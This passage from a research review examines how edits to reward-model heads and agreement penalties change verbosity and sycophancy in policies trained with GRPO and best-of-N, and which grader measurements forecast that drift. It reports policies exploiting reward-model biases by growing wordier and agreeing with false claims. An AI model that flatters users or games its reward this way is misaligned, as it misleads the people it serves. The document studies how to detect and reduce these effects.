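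The original head made both policies wordier, as its poor result on Arena-StyleConflict suggested it would. The edited head largely prevented this in Qwen and reversed it in Llama.

The edit probably did not just train the policies less by shrinking the differences between scores, because GRPO largely corrects for this by rescaling the scores for each prompt. Quality also improved at least as much with the edited head as with the original for Qwen, and almost as much for Llama.

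The benchmark result did not predict the size of the drift. The same original head added 57 words to Qwen's answers but only 17 to Llama's. Best-of-N also did not predict which policy the edit would affect more in training. At every N, the edit shortened the selected answers more for Llama than for Qwen (38 words against 25 at N = 16), but in training it made a larger difference for Qwen (46 words against 27).

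The results for sycophancy are much less certain. On 100 prompts, Qwen gave four fewer sycophantic answers with the edited head than with the original, and Llama gave eight fewer. Together they gave 19 sycophantic answers with the original head and 7 with the edited one. A gap that large would be fairly unlikely by chance if the answers were independent, but both policies answered the same prompts.

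The benchmark results also gave little reason to expect the sycophancy edit itself to cause this fall in sycophancy. That edit alone lowered RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The fall may have come from edits for other attributes, since BiasReducer's directions overlap.

Another option is to leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a given prompt:

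$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $\beta$, $m_1$ and $m_0$ have the same meanings as in the drift formula. The right penalty can change a lot with the optimisation strength $\beta$. In the earlier invented example where rare answers without the attribute score highest, the penalty is 0.77 at strength 1, 0.19 at strength 10 and zero at strength 30. A steering slope or an edit effect contains no information about the planned strength of training, so a developer cannot work out the right penalty from either.

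Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with this penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from a reward and found that best-of-N then selected fewer sycophantic answers.

### Which measurements forecast the outcome

The table covers these experiments and two from earlier sections: Wang, Zhang and colleagues' forecasts for altered reward models, and the comparison of RM-Bench scores with trained policies.

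| Measurement on the grader | Policy changed by | Did it forecast the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap between instructed answers (Shapira and colleagues) | Best-of-N | Yes, for the direction of sycophancy |
| Within-prompt correlation with length (Fein and colleagues) | Best-of-64 | Yes, for which model would gain accuracy on GSM8K |
| Effect of padding a correct solution (Fein and colleagues) | Best-of-64 | No, since four models with a penalty gained nothing from removal |
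| Agreement with people who chose the shorter answer (Liu and colleagues) | Best-of-N and GRPO | Yes for direction, no for size |
| Within-prompt correlation with length (Singhal and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Yes, for direction |
| Regression weight for agreement (Sharma and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Partly, since only some kinds of sycophancy rose |
| Covariance with the change in score (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Further training | Explained 82% of the movement |
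| Deletion edits (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Further training | Explained 50% of the movement |
| Accuracy when the wrong answer has the richer style (RM-Bench) | Reinforcement learning | Suggestive, with only four reward models |

The measurements that forecast policies best were those that used answers a policy might plausibly write and kept whatever normally accompanies the attribute. This comparison isn't entirely fair to text edits, because researchers usually made them to learn what a grader responds to, not to forecast a policy. Only Wang, Zhang and colleagues turned edit effects into a numerical forecast and compared it with a covariance on the same policies.

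The table also mixes easy and hard forecasts. It is easy to forecast that a policy will write longer answers when its reward model's scores rise steeply with length. It is harder to forecast how much longer the answers will be, or which of two policies will change more, and most of these experiments did not include such forecasts.

### Forecasts from activations

None of these experiments used a steering slope to forecast a policy. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) comes closest, and Nadaf adapted its method to reward models. Chen and colleagues look for directions in the policy instead of the reward model. To find a direction for sycophancy, they have a model answer questions under system prompts that encourage or discourage it, then take the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts.

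The direction for a trait such as sycophancy can be used to forecast how fine-tuning on a set of example answers will change a model. Before training, the example answers are compared with the model's own answers to the same prompts, to see which lie further along the direction and by how much. If the examples lie further towards sycophancy, fine-tuning tends to make the model more sycophantic. The size of the difference predicted the size of the change across many datasets, including some not designed to teach the trait.

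This is good evidence that activations can help forecast training, but the forecast depends on the training answers and involves no grader. One extension, proposed here, is to score the base policy's own answers with the reward model and calculate the covariance between those scores and the answers' positions along the policy's sycophancy direction. This is the covariance that drives weak optimisation, with position replacing a yes-or-no label. No judge would need to label each answer, but any fault in the direction would affect the result.

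*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses steering during training itself, again in the policy. It steers the starting model towards a concept and measures how much more probable each answer becomes:

$$A(x, y) = \log \pi_{\text{steered}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose steering towards flattery raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 3 and that of the rejected answer by 1. The difference of 2 suggests that flattery explains part of the preference. The method reduces how strongly this comparison pushes the policy during DPO, so the policy is less likely to learn flattery from it. For small doses, $A$ is roughly the dose multiplied by the slope of an answer's log-probability under steering, rather than the slope of its reward.

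Nadaf lists the key question for reward models as untested: if an edit to the reward head stops a reward model from favouring verbosity in a probe, will a policy trained on that model also stop becoming more verbose? Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that it can, at least for one reward model and two policies. But they chose their directions by covariance and did not report steering slopes, so their results don't show whether a steep slope identifies the edits worth making.

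Nadaf also proposes a stricter test. Researchers would train a reward model while leaving one aspect of quality out of its evaluation, then use a diagnostic score to predict which aspect a policy will exploit. Only after making this prediction would they train a policy to check it.

None of the studies covered here compares steering slopes, edit effects and trained policies side by side. The Skywork model that Nadaf tested would be a good place to start, because its slopes for agreement and verbosity are positive while the text probes for both are negative. Researchers could repeat both measurements on answers from one base policy, calculate the covariance of each attribute with the score, and then train that policy on the reward.

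The comparison needs the covariance because, if the policy became more agreeable, this would match the positive slope even if the cause was that its agreeable answers were more often correct. Repeating the experiment with several base policies would help separate the two explanations, since the covariance would change between policies while the grader stayed the same.
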